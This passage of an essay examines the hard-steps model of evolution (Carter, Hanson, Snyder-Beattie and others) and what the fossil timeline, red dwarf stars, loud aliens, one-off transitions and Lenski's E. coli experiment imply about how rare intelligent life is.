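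Whichever theory is right, natural selection can work quickly. Carter estimated that even an advantage of about 1 per cent could bring major changes to a population like ours within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. He reckoned that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to produce a civilisation than it would have if selection had always pushed strongly towards one. But selection favours whatever helps at the time, and circumstances keep changing. Some animals, for example, adapted to life on land and then went back to the sea. Engineers who know what they want to build can avoid this kind of delay, though knowing the goal helps less where no series of small improvements leads to it.

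### The hard-steps model

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several steps. Some are easy. Eyes should evolve quickly compared with the age of the Earth, because even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere. Wings seem more difficult, because a rudimentary wing is usually a burden, and no known organism has evolved a freely turning wheel. A hard step is a necessary step whose expected waiting time is longer than the habitable window. Carter calls hard steps "critical" and ignores the easy ones, which evolution will almost certainly complete in time.

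Whether a step is hard depends on both the step and the time available. Carter compares this to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Let λ be the chance per unit of time that a step happens once it becomes possible. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. For a hard step, λt stays fairly small throughout the window.

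Now suppose that two hard steps must happen in order. If the first happens at time s, the second has only t − s left, and its chance of happening is about λ₂(t − s). Adding up over all the times at which the first step could happen gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. Each further step multiplies the result by another rate and raises the power of t by one, so for n steps:

chance of completing all n steps by time t ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × t^n / n!

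Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a planet with four hard steps stays habitable for twice as long, its chance of success is therefore about 16 times as great. Carter's original version had equal rates and let the steps happen in any order, but the only difference that matters here is the constant in front of t^n.

We know that evolution succeeded on Earth, so we need the chance of having finished by time t *given* that all the steps happen within the window T. To get it, we divide the formula for t by the same formula for T. The rates and the n! cancel, leaving:

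chance of having finished by t, given success within T = (t/T)^n

With n hard steps, the chance that the final step has happened *by* time t is proportional to t^n, while the chance that it happens in a short interval around t is proportional to t^(n−1). With one hard step, for instance, a successful planet is equally likely to finish at any point in the window. Some accounts confuse the two chances. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, for example, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) write that the probability of the final step happening "at" time t is proportional to t^n.

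The formula (t/T)^n implies that successful planets finish at nT/(n + 1) on average, which leaves T/(n + 1) of the window unused. The steps also take equal time on average, and Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) gives a short proof. A hard step is about as likely to happen in one year of the window as in any other, so every way of dividing the window between the n steps and the time left over is about equally probable. None of these n + 1 periods is special, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1).

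When two very unlikely steps both happen within a limited time, the less likely one doesn't take longer on average. The statistician David Aldous (2016), in *Lecture 12*, gives the example of a 50-year-old man who won the lottery after turning 20 and was later struck by lightning. As long as both events were very unlikely, the average time is ten years from his 20th birthday to the lottery win, ten from the win to the lightning, and ten from the lightning to the present, whichever event was less likely.

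Hanson's example is a person who has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The first lock has one dial and each later lock has one more, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before. The person opens all five within the hour only about once in 10,000 attempts. The times below are the usual wait for each lock and the average wait in those rare successes.

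| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The four-dial and five-dial locks take the same time, even though the five-dial lock is ten times harder, and a fifty-dial lock would take no longer in the cases where it opened. We therefore cannot infer a hard step's difficulty from how long it took.

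The same mathematics works in medicine. According to the multistage theory of cancer, a cell turns cancerous only after several unlikely mutations. Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, notes that researchers have successfully tested a mathematically identical model against statistics on when cancers occur. Unlike those researchers, who had many patients, we have only one planet to study.

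### How many hard steps were there?

Suppose the Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago, when liquid water first appeared, and will stay habitable to complex life for another 1.1 billion years. The window T is then 5.5 billion years, and we arrived 80 per cent of the way through it. The chance of finishing at least this early is 0.8^n.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing within 4.4 billion years, given success | Average time left over |
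|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.75 billion years |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 690 million years |
| 12 | 7% | 420 million years |
| 20 | 1% | 260 million years |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 54 million years |

The 1.1 billion years left over match the average for four steps, but this is weak evidence for exactly four. The probability of arriving when we did is highest for four or five steps, and half as high for one step or for twelve. The fit becomes poor only at about twenty steps.

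Estimates of n have risen since 1983, mainly because scientists now expect the window to close sooner. Carter first assumed the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. That would put us near the middle of the window, which suggests one or two hard steps. He thought three or more would be difficult to reconcile with so much remaining time. His examples of hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

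This surprised Carter, who had expected n to be at least several tens because the fossil record seemed to show a fairly steady series of advances, one every hundred million years or so. He saw two possible explanations. One was that some unforeseen change in the climate would have ended the window soon, in which case n could be large. The other was that many famous advances had never been necessary. The placenta, for instance, may have been unlikely to evolve, but Carter saw no obvious reason why egg-laying animals could not have built a civilisation. He preferred the second explanation and thought people tend to regard any feature they happen to have as essential to "higher development".

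Later climate research supported a shorter window. The Sun grows brighter as it ages and should make the Earth too hot for complex life long before it runs out of fuel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the remaining time at 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, used about a billion years and concluded that there were fewer than ten hard steps, with four as the best guess.

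Carter revised his own estimate at about the same time. He assumed a window of about six billion years, of which five-sixths had passed, and found that between four and eight steps would fit. To choose within that range, he looked for important events at roughly equal intervals in the fossil record. He listed the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large multicellular animals and humans. He settled on five hard steps if life began on Earth, or six if the earliest step took place on Mars and life then spread here.

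Hanson had already used the spacing of fossils to reach a higher figure, seven to nine. He counted about five roughly equal periods between major changes, although they ranged from about half a billion years to about two billion, the longest being the one before large complex cells appear. He also warned that fossils may give misleading dates for hard steps. The oldest known fossils come from about the oldest rocks that could preserve them, so life may be considerably older. Complex cells could have evolved in small populations that left no trace and spread only once there was enough oxygen.

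The even spacing is poor evidence that these events were hard steps. Individual gaps vary a lot under the model, with a standard deviation of at least three-quarters of the average in Hanson's example, so the model also fits quite uneven histories. Events that happened at random times, for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, would show the same pattern. Evenly spaced events are also easier to find if you choose them after seeing the dates.

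Waltham tested the fit more formally. He assumed that intelligence took four billion years of a five-billion-year window, the same proportion as in the table above, and found that any number of hard steps from 1 to 16 was statistically acceptable. He then treated the origin of life as the earliest hard step and assumed that it happened within 700 million years of the first liquid water. This narrowed the range to between 1 and 12, with the best fit between 3 and 6.

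Even that range depends on uncertain dates. If the Earth has only 500 million habitable years left and life began within 200 million years of the first water, Waltham's best estimate rises to seven, and much larger numbers become harder to exclude. If the Earth has 1.5 billion years left and we accept no evidence of life older than the 1.9-billion-year-old bacterial fossils of the Gunflint Formation, the range falls to between two and four. Waltham adds that the origin of life may not have been a hard step, and that intelligence may have followed inevitably from some earlier innovation.

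Accounting for easy steps only slightly lowers the estimated number of hard steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) includes easy steps in its model by adding up their average durations. If they took 600 million years in total, the hard steps had to fit into 4.9 billion years instead of 5.5 billion. With 1.1 billion years left over, the estimated number of hard steps would fall from four to about three and a half.

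### Changing odds and alternative routes

A model in which each step has a constant chance of happening every year is obviously too simple. But Hanson's blog post *New Hard Steps Results* explains that the chance need only be nearly constant over the time a successful planet has available, which is much shorter than the step's expected wait.

Aldous extended this result to steps whose chance per year starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time spent waiting. This might describe a step that becomes possible only as useful mutations build up. Hard steps of this kind still take similar times however difficult they are, but the average time left over is half the average length of a step, because a step is now unlikely to happen soon after the one before it. In the example above, 1.1 billion years left over would suggest two hard steps instead of four. So the finding that hard steps take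 similar times is more robust than the estimate of how many there were.

Another objection is that there may be very many routes to intelligence besides the one evolution took on Earth, and the model appears to consider only one. Aldous's *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) gives a mathematical argument that this objection "has no force". He represents the possible histories as a tree. At each fork, several developments are possible, and whichever happens first determines which branch evolution follows. The links in the tree can differ in difficulty by any amount.

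The reason is similar to the one in Hanson's proof. If every possible development at a fork is very unlikely to occur within the window, the alternatives hardly affect the timing of the one that occurs. So a history that reaches intelligence has the same pattern of dates as a single chain of hard steps.

A thousand equally unlikely routes to intelligence would make it about a thousand times more likely to evolve. Carl Sagan made this point against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who thought that human-like intelligence was very unlikely to evolve elsewhere. With enough routes, some development at each fork would probably happen quickly, and the steps would no longer be hard. Aldous's result preserves the model's conclusions about timing, but it is not evidence that the steps were improbable, and he calls the whole theory "highly speculative".

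The model also leaves out steps that a planet gets only one chance to pass. For example, a planet either forms around a suitable star or it doesn't, and waiting longer will not help. Some biological steps may be similar. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* gives the example of life that dies out unless it helps stabilise the planet's climate within roughly its first billion years. A step like this could eliminate all but one planet in a million without changing the expected dates on the planets that pass. So even if the number of hard steps, n, is small, evolution could still have needed a great deal of luck.

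### Hundreds of steps, or none

Within those limits, the date of our arrival is strong evidence against a history with hundreds of hard steps. If there had been a hundred, we would expect to have arrived about 54 million years before the end of the window, and the chance of having 1.1 billion years left would be about 1 in 5 billion. So most of the many changes between the earliest cells and the human brain must have been easy, unnecessary or replaceable. Hanson goes further and infers that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years.

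Dividing the difficulty among many easy steps avoids this conclusion only if the steps happen to take the right amount of time, which is the coincidence that Carter found implausible. Suppose there were a thousand steps, each with an expected wait of 10 million years. Together they would usually take about 10 billion years, and the rare planets that finished within 5.5 billion would typically have only about 12 million years left. If each step took a million years instead, intelligence would evolve after about a billion years, and we would be inexplicably late. Steps of 4.4 million years each would match our date well.

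Our lateness is also evidence that intelligence does not evolve very easily, but Non-hard Intelligence requires only that most planets with life produce intelligence before their window closes. If this took a single random event with an expected wait of 4.4 billion years, about 71 per cent of planets with windows like ours would produce intelligence in time. Under SSA, our date would lower the odds of this hypothesis relative to Hard Intelligence by only about a third. So the evolutionary argument can still hold despite our lateness, if we accept a typical time close to the length of the window.

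The date of our arrival also sets no upper limit on how improbable intelligence is. If there were four hard steps with an expected wait of 55 billion years each, about one planet in 240,000 would complete them within the window. If each of the four steps had an expected wait of 10^250 windows, the chance would be about as low as the 1 in 10^1000 of Hard Intelligence. In both cases, the planets that succeeded would have an average of about 1.1 billion years left in the window.

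## How rare do the fossil dates make intelligent life?

The fossil dates are consistent with intelligent life being extraordinarily rare, but they don't establish that it is. Researchers using similar dates have reached conclusions ranging from mild pessimism to odds of less than one in a trillion per planet, mainly because they chose different prior probabilities.

Carter assumed that each step was hard and asked how many steps there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and asked how hard each one was likely to have been.

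### Turning dates into probabilities

The model has up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language. Each can happen only after the one before it, and then has a constant chance of happening each year. If that chance is λ, the probability density for waiting t years is λe^(−λt). Multiplying these densities gives the probability density for the whole sequence of dates.

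Nobody can observe a sequence that failed to finish while the planet was habitable, so the model corrects for this by dividing by the chance of success:

likelihood = probability of the observed dates ÷ probability that all n transitions finish within the window T

When every transition is very slow, e^(−λt) is close to 1 and the top of the fraction is approximately λ₁λ₂…λₙ. The bottom is the hard-steps formula, λ₁λ₂…λₙ × T^n / n!. The rates cancel, and the likelihood levels off at n!/T^n instead of falling to zero. Making a slow transition ten times slower makes both our dates and success ten times less probable, so our dates remain just as common among the planets that succeed.

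The dates rule out only the very fast rates, because a transition that took a billion years is very unlikely to have an expected wait of only 100 million years. Without the correction, the same dates would make it almost certain that all the transitions normally finish within 100 billion years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave each expected wait a log-uniform prior from about five minutes (roughly the time a fast bacterium takes to divide) to 10^19 years. In their main calculations, they assumed that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction appeared 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence arrived roughly today. They also assumed that the Earth stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total.

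The table gives the probability that the rates are high enough for intelligent life to have more than a 1 per cent chance, or more than a one-in-a-trillion chance, of evolving in time on a planet like ours.

| Transitions included | Above 1%, before the dates | Above 1%, after | Above 1 in 10^12, before | Above 1 in 10^12, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
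| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 51% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex and intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

If these figures are right, premise 2 of the evolutionary argument is almost certainly false. The figures are fairly sensitive to the dates. For example, the 2.6 per cent rises to 6.8 per cent if life began 4.2 billion years ago on a planet that became habitable 4.3 billion years ago, and the window lasts 5.8 billion years. But changing one date rarely changes the overall conclusion. Even evidence of complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years for them to evolve.

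### How much the prior contributes

The drop from 42 to 2.6 per cent depends on the prior, so it may be weaker evidence that intelligence is rare than it looks. The prior assigned most of the original 42 per cent to waits of between minutes and millions of years, which few biologists would have believed for the origin of life or of language. Once the fossil dates rule those out, the probability is spread over the remaining orders of magnitude, nearly all of which are hopelessly long. The number of these long waits depends on the longest wait the prior allows.

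Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out how low the ceiling on each expected wait would have to be to give a more hopeful answer.

| Number of transitions | Ceiling that puts 10% of the probability on a better than 10% chance of success | Ceiling that puts 50% there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 trillion years | 16 billion years |
| 3 | 40 billion years | 6 billion years |
| 4 | 16 billion years | 4 billion years |

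They consider such ceilings unrealistically low, because a transition might need a rare combination of many parts. If it needs a particular setting of N two-way switches, its rate falls as 2^−N, which quickly becomes tiny. They compare this with a protein of 300 units, which has more than 10^285 possible shapes. Modern proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that do, but there was no such selection before life began.

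This is a good reason not to exclude very long waits, but it doesn't justify giving a wait of 10^18 years the same probability as one of 10^10 years. The published percentages also seem to come from a higher maximum wait than the stated one. Two transitions with expected waits of 10^19 years each would still succeed about once in 10^19 attempts, yet the results give a 32 per cent probability that the chance of success is below 1 in 10^24. The exact percentages therefore deserve less trust than the general pattern.

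Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of oxygen could explain the delay. In this version, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed, about 340 million years ago. Both transitions then look quick, which makes fast rates considerably more probable. But for the same reason as before, more than 60 per cent of the probability remains on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion.

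Only SIA removes them, because it weights each set of rates by the chance that those rates produce intelligence, which cancels the division by that same chance in the likelihood. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would undermine their result but set SIA aside because of its counterintuitive consequences.

### Does life's early start help?

A fast rate looks most plausible for the earliest transition, the origin of life. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, had already studied this transition alone, using the same kind of correction. They compared how long life took to appear with how long it could have taken and still left time for intelligence to evolve. On their optimistic figures, life appeared within 200 million years but could have taken up to 3 billion, so the dates favour a very high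 rate over a very low one by 15 to 1 (3 billion divided by 200 million). On conservative figures, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

They then tried three priors on the optimistic figures. A prior uniform in the rate implied that life starts easily, a prior uniform in the expected wait implied the opposite, and the dates hardly changed either result. The dates had a noticeable effect only with a log-uniform prior. Even then, there was still a 12 per cent probability that life typically takes more than a billion years to begin, although that prior excluded waits longer than a trillion years.

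The astronomer David Kipping objected that the bounds of a log-uniform prior are arbitrary. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), he instead put the prior on f, the fraction of reruns of the Earth's history in which a transition would happen in time. He used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to express ignorance, which here is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)). It favours values near 0 and 1 and needs no arbitrary bounds.

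Kipping estimated the rates for life and intelligence together. The odds favored a fast origin of life over a slow one by at least 2.8 to 1 based on undisputed microfossils, or 8.7 to 1 based on disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago. The dates ruled out a very fast rate for intelligence, but they were only about one and a half times as likely if intelligence typically takes far longer than it did on Earth as they were on average across all possible rates.

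Kipping found "3:2 betting odds" for rare intelligence, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found it overwhelmingly likely. Their priors account for most of the gap. The Jeffreys prior assigns only about 6 per cent probability to values of f below 1 per cent, and less than one in a million to values below one in a trillion. Someone using it has nearly ruled out extreme rarity before looking at any fossils. This prior is hard to call neutral if a transition might depend on an unknown number of coincidences, each multiplying the odds against it.

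The case for a fast origin of life has since become stronger. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) used the estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. The minimum odds in favor of a fast origin are the length of the habitable window divided by twice the time life took to appear. If the window is 5.3 billion years and life took about 200 million years to appear, the minimum odds are 13 to 1. Kipping adds that the date may turn out to be wrong, and that conditions like the early Earth's may be rare.

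*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) goes further and rejects the correction for selection. It argues that life on Earth is "old evidence", and that we should assess its probability as of a time before life began, when the Earth was a typical lifeless planet. But no one picked the Earth as a test case at that time. We are asking about this planet because life arose here, and the correction accounts for that.

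Brewer and colleagues show that some of the formulas in this debate only appear to disagree, because one treats our own date of arrival as evidence and another treats it as already known. When they include all the evidence, the early start of life still fits a very low rate of life's origin. In any case, an easy origin of life would remove only one possible obstacle to intelligence. The evolutionary argument is about planets that already have life, so it depends on the later transitions.

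### Would other planets need the same transitions?

In a 2022 review for Inference, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver criticised the 2021 study on biological grounds. He compared our ancestors to a crow that is 40 minutes into a 50-minute test and has solved a series of puzzles of unknown difficulty. We can use the crow's times to judge how hard the puzzles are for other crows, but only if other crows exist. Lineweaver sees no reason to expect that life elsewhere would face the puzzles our lineage solved.

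Complex cells, the kind of sex found in animals and plants, and human-like intelligence all arose within our own branch of the tree of life, and hundreds of other lineages never acquired them. Lineweaver compares calculating their probability elsewhere to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when it will happen on other planets. He also thinks we should not expect human-like intelligence elsewhere, but he argues that the calculation cannot support that conclusion because it treats evolution as a progression towards *Homo sapiens*.

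Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly anticipate Lineweaver's objection in their 2021 study. They explicitly make their conclusion about aliens conditional on aliens needing similar transitions. They also argue that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most observers would have taken it, so we should expect to find it in our own past. This argument assumes, as SSA does, that we are a typical civilisation. It also counts only against much easier routes, not against Sagan's suggestion that there are many equally difficult ones. Lineweaver's objection therefore limits what we can infer from the percentages about intelligence in general.

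### The test from red dwarf stars

The hard-steps model implies that almost all civilisations should live around red dwarfs if planets there are as suitable as the Earth. These small, dim stars make up about three-quarters of all stars, and a typical one lasts about a trillion years. If intelligence requires two hard steps, having a hundred times as long to complete them raises the chance of success about 10,000-fold, and more steps raise it further. Since we don't live around a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something must make red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than the Earth, a prediction they expect climate models and similar tools to confirm.

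*Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) finds that if our position is just luck and intelligence is rare, we would be about a 1 per cent outlier. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) also took into account that we live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of the period in which stars will shine. He simulated the lives of a million stars and compared several explanations of both facts. The results favoured the hypothesis that stars below some mass never host observers over luck by about 1,600 to 1, and over the hypothesis that planets simply stop being habitable long before their stars die by about 33 to 1. If planets stay suitable for at most 10 billion years, the simulation rules out observers around stars below about a third of the Sun's mass, which make up some two-thirds of all stars, with 95 per cent confidence.

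Observations of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 fit this so far. Its two innermost planets appear to have no atmosphere, although the results for a third, farther out, are inconclusive. But lifeless red dwarfs would only weakly support the hard-steps model, because Kipping predicted them without hard steps, assuming only a fixed delay of 3 billion years and that we are typical observers. Finding that red dwarf planets are good homes for complex life would be much stronger evidence against the combination of hard steps and typicality.

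The premise that we are typical also supports less than it seems to. Brewer and colleagues point out that we would be typical of individual observers, not of civilisations, so our orbiting a Sun-like star might mean only that planets of such stars have larger populations. They conclude that red dwarfs probably don't host a large majority of the universe's observers, but could host about as many as Sun-like stars do.

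### Loud aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and three co-authors explain our early date without assuming that red dwarfs are barren. They combine the hard-steps formula with estimates of when stars form and how long planets stay habitable. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are usually among the earliest 1 per cent of civilisations. Even if the limit is 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us among the earliest 11 per cent, approximately.

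They propose that "loud" civilisations set a deadline for others to evolve. Loud civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, the many civilisations that would otherwise have evolved later never will, and our early date is no longer surprising.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the Earth's history, and the rate at which loud civilisations appear by treating our date as typical of when they start. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no loud civilisations. Slow expansion would leave huge altered regions in view, but if loud civilisations expand at more than about half the speed of light, they have already reached most of the places from which anyone could see them. Hanson and colleagues estimate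 that loud civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Kipping found that a universal deadline of this kind explained the evidence about 70 times less well than barren red dwarfs did, because it doesn't explain why we live around a star like the Sun. Hanson and colleagues question the general idea that red dwarfs are barren. They reply that the usual reasons for it, such as flares and planets that always turn the same face to their star, assume that advanced life must follow a path like ours. Many planets may be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would matter little. Both explanations can also be true, since small stars could be barren while loud civilisations still impose a deadline.

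If the loud-alien model is right, there is about one loud civilisation for every million galaxies. Quiet civilisations could be much more common, but unless they outnumber loud ones by more than ten thousand to one, we shouldn't expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. So few civilisations among our galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars would be far too few for premise 2 if most of those stars had a planet with life. But if life hardly ever begins, civilisations could be this rare even if intelligence evolves on most planets with life.

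## Were the one-off steps in our history really improbable?

The one-off steps in our history may not have been improbable. An innovation can appear only once in the history of life without being improbable, and changes in the Earth's environment can explain much of the delay before humans evolved. These explanations weaken the evidence that the steps were hard, but they are not evidence that the steps were easy.

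A one-off transition, which biologists call an evolutionary singularity, is an innovation that arose only once, as far as anyone knows. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that every hard step should be a one-off transition. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, so they can't be very improbable, but something that happened once in four billion years might be.

Mills and colleagues, a team of Earth scientists and astronomers, questioned this inference in the journal *Science Advances*. They compared eight published lists of hard steps and selected the five most common candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The origin of life and *Homo sapiens* were on all eight lists, while multicellular animals were on only four.

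The case for calling the five candidate steps improbable depends mostly on their having happened only once, because even spacing is weak evidence for hard steps. The average gap between the candidates is about 840 million years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This spacing appears to fit the hard-steps model well, and Mills and colleagues accept that it makes the model more plausible.

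### Rivals that left no trace

A step may look unique because the other lineages that took it have died out. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij investigated this possibility in 2006 by comparing 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The apparently unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old, as we would expect if evidence of other lineages disappears with time.

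Vermeij also looked at recent innovations that evolved several times, such as a tooth on the shell that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups that evolved such an innovation and left fossils, between half and three-quarters had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily vanish. And if two closely related lineages evolved the same innovation long ago, later mutations could make it impossible to tell that it had evolved twice. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports his conclusion that repeated evolution has probably been frequent throughout the history of life.

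A small amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how a step could happen more than once and still look like a one-off. Plants and algae descend from a cell that permanently took in a photosynthesising bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a one-off. But *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, and that bacterium now imports proteins that the amoeba makes. We know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised their fossils as a separate origin.

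Complex cells may have a similar history. They probably arose when an archaeon, a kind of simple cell, formed a partnership with a bacterium. Some puzzling fossils from that period could come from separate mergers that left no descendants. *Paulinella* supports this only indirectly, because it was already a complex cell when it captured its partner. Lost evidence also explains the oldest candidates much better than it explains *Homo sapiens*, the only recent one.

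### Exclusion by the first lineage

The first lineage to make an innovation may stop others from repeating it. Darwin used this idea to explain why new life isn't still forming today. He thought that any matter beginning to develop into life "would be instantly devoured or absorbed" by existing life.

Phototrophy, the use of light for energy, is a good test case because it evolved only twice, as far as we know. One form uses chlorophyll and the other a pigment called retinal. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff modelled why there has been no third in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026). The retinal system is a single small protein that pumps one proton across a membrane for each photon it absorbs. The chlorophyll system is more than five times as heavy, but it typically pumps two to four protons per photon. Chlorophyll therefore works better in dim light and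 retinal in bright light. A new system would be inefficient at first, so one of the two established systems would outcompete it at any light level.

Burnetti and colleagues think that retinal came first. It can't power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter, so even a crude chlorophyll system could do something new, which would explain why the retinal system didn't shut it out. They predict that any biosphere will have at most two developed forms of phototrophy, and only one if the first form can do both jobs.

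The model explains why newcomers would fail, but not how often they arise. The two early origins are better evidence that phototrophy is fairly easy to evolve. However, the candidate hard step is narrower. It is photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which may have evolved only once, in the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria.

An innovation can also destroy the conditions it needed to arise. Life began in air without oxygen and probably could not have begun otherwise. Photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, so life would be unlikely to start again on Earth even if it starts easily on young planets.

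Some biologists doubt that exclusion explains why complex cells are unique. Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove all their near relatives to extinction. *Paulinella* is also a counterexample to strict exclusion, because it became photosynthetic when plants and algae were already well established, though they may have kept it from spreading.

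### Humans and other hominins

Exclusion could also explain why only one living species has built a civilisation. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), or even among primates generally. Our species may then have taken over the niche and driven the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals.

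Even if they did, the Neanderthals would be weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because they inherited much of their biology from ancestors they shared with us. A second success from the same starting point would suggest only that the last steps were easy.

Our uniqueness is also hard to interpret because the first species on any planet that can ask how intelligence evolved will find no predecessors, whether such species evolve easily or not. It will probably also be alone for a long time. If a new lineage reaches this level every 50 million years on average, the chance that a second one would have appeared in the 300,000 years since the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils is only about 0.6 per cent, even if humans did nothing to prevent it. So our being alone is almost no evidence that our kind of intelligence is hard to evolve. Abilities that we share with other animals are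 more informative, because they could have evolved many times before anyone asked the question.

### A rare step in twelve flasks

Nobody can rerun the history of the Earth, but biologists have watched one rare step happen in a laboratory and then tried to repeat it. In 1988 Richard Lenski set up twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in separate flasks and fed them a small amount of glucose. The liquid also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, cells in one flask evolved the ability to use citrate in oxygen, and that population later grew to several times its former size.

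*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) noted that no other population had evolved the ability to use citrate after 30 years. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that this is still true.

The flasks are isolated from each other, so the successful population can't have stopped the other eleven from succeeding. They also show how misleading a single success can be. An observer who knew only the successful flask's history would see that the step took 31,000 generations. But the other eleven populations have each gone more than 70,000 generations without it, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource*. That makes one success in roughly 800,000 generations across the twelve populations.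 If the chance per generation were constant, the average wait would be about 25 times as long as the wait in the successful flask, though an estimate from one success is very rough.

The chance of evolving citrate use was probably not constant. The step might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in that particular population. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, tested these explanations in three sets of replays, restarting evolution from samples frozen throughout the experiment (*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia*, 2011). Citrate use evolved much more often from later samples than from earlier ones, as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains. No sample from before generation 20,000 produced it.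 Earlier mutations had evidently made the step more likely, although it remained rare.

Minnich and Hovde are less convinced that history was decisive. Their laboratory had obtained citrate-using *E. coli* much faster by selecting for that ability directly, so they attribute the long wait to the conditions of Lenski's experiment. The two findings are compatible, because a change may evolve rarely when nothing consistently favours the earlier steps it depends on, but quickly when selection favours it directly. Engineers who know their goal hope for a similar advantage. But using citrate is a tiny change compared with the origin of complex cells, since *E. coli* already had a gene for taking in citrate and only needed to switch it on when oxygen was present.

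### Oxygen and the timetable

If the candidate steps were not improbable, something else must explain why they took so long. Carter could think of no particular reason for such a delay. Mills and colleagues answer that Earth was uninhabitable for the organisms in question for most of its history. Their alternative model has no hard steps. In it, each innovation had to wait until the environment could support it, and evolution as a whole moved at the pace of slow changes in the planet.

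Oxygen is their main example. The table shows how much each development needs as a percentage of the present level.

| Development | Oxygen needed | When the air reliably contained enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Multicellular animals | Perhaps 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | 420–400 million years ago |
| Fire in the open air | At least 88% | At about the same time |

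The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. If that figure is right, humans could not have lived on Earth for long during the first 91 per cent of its history.

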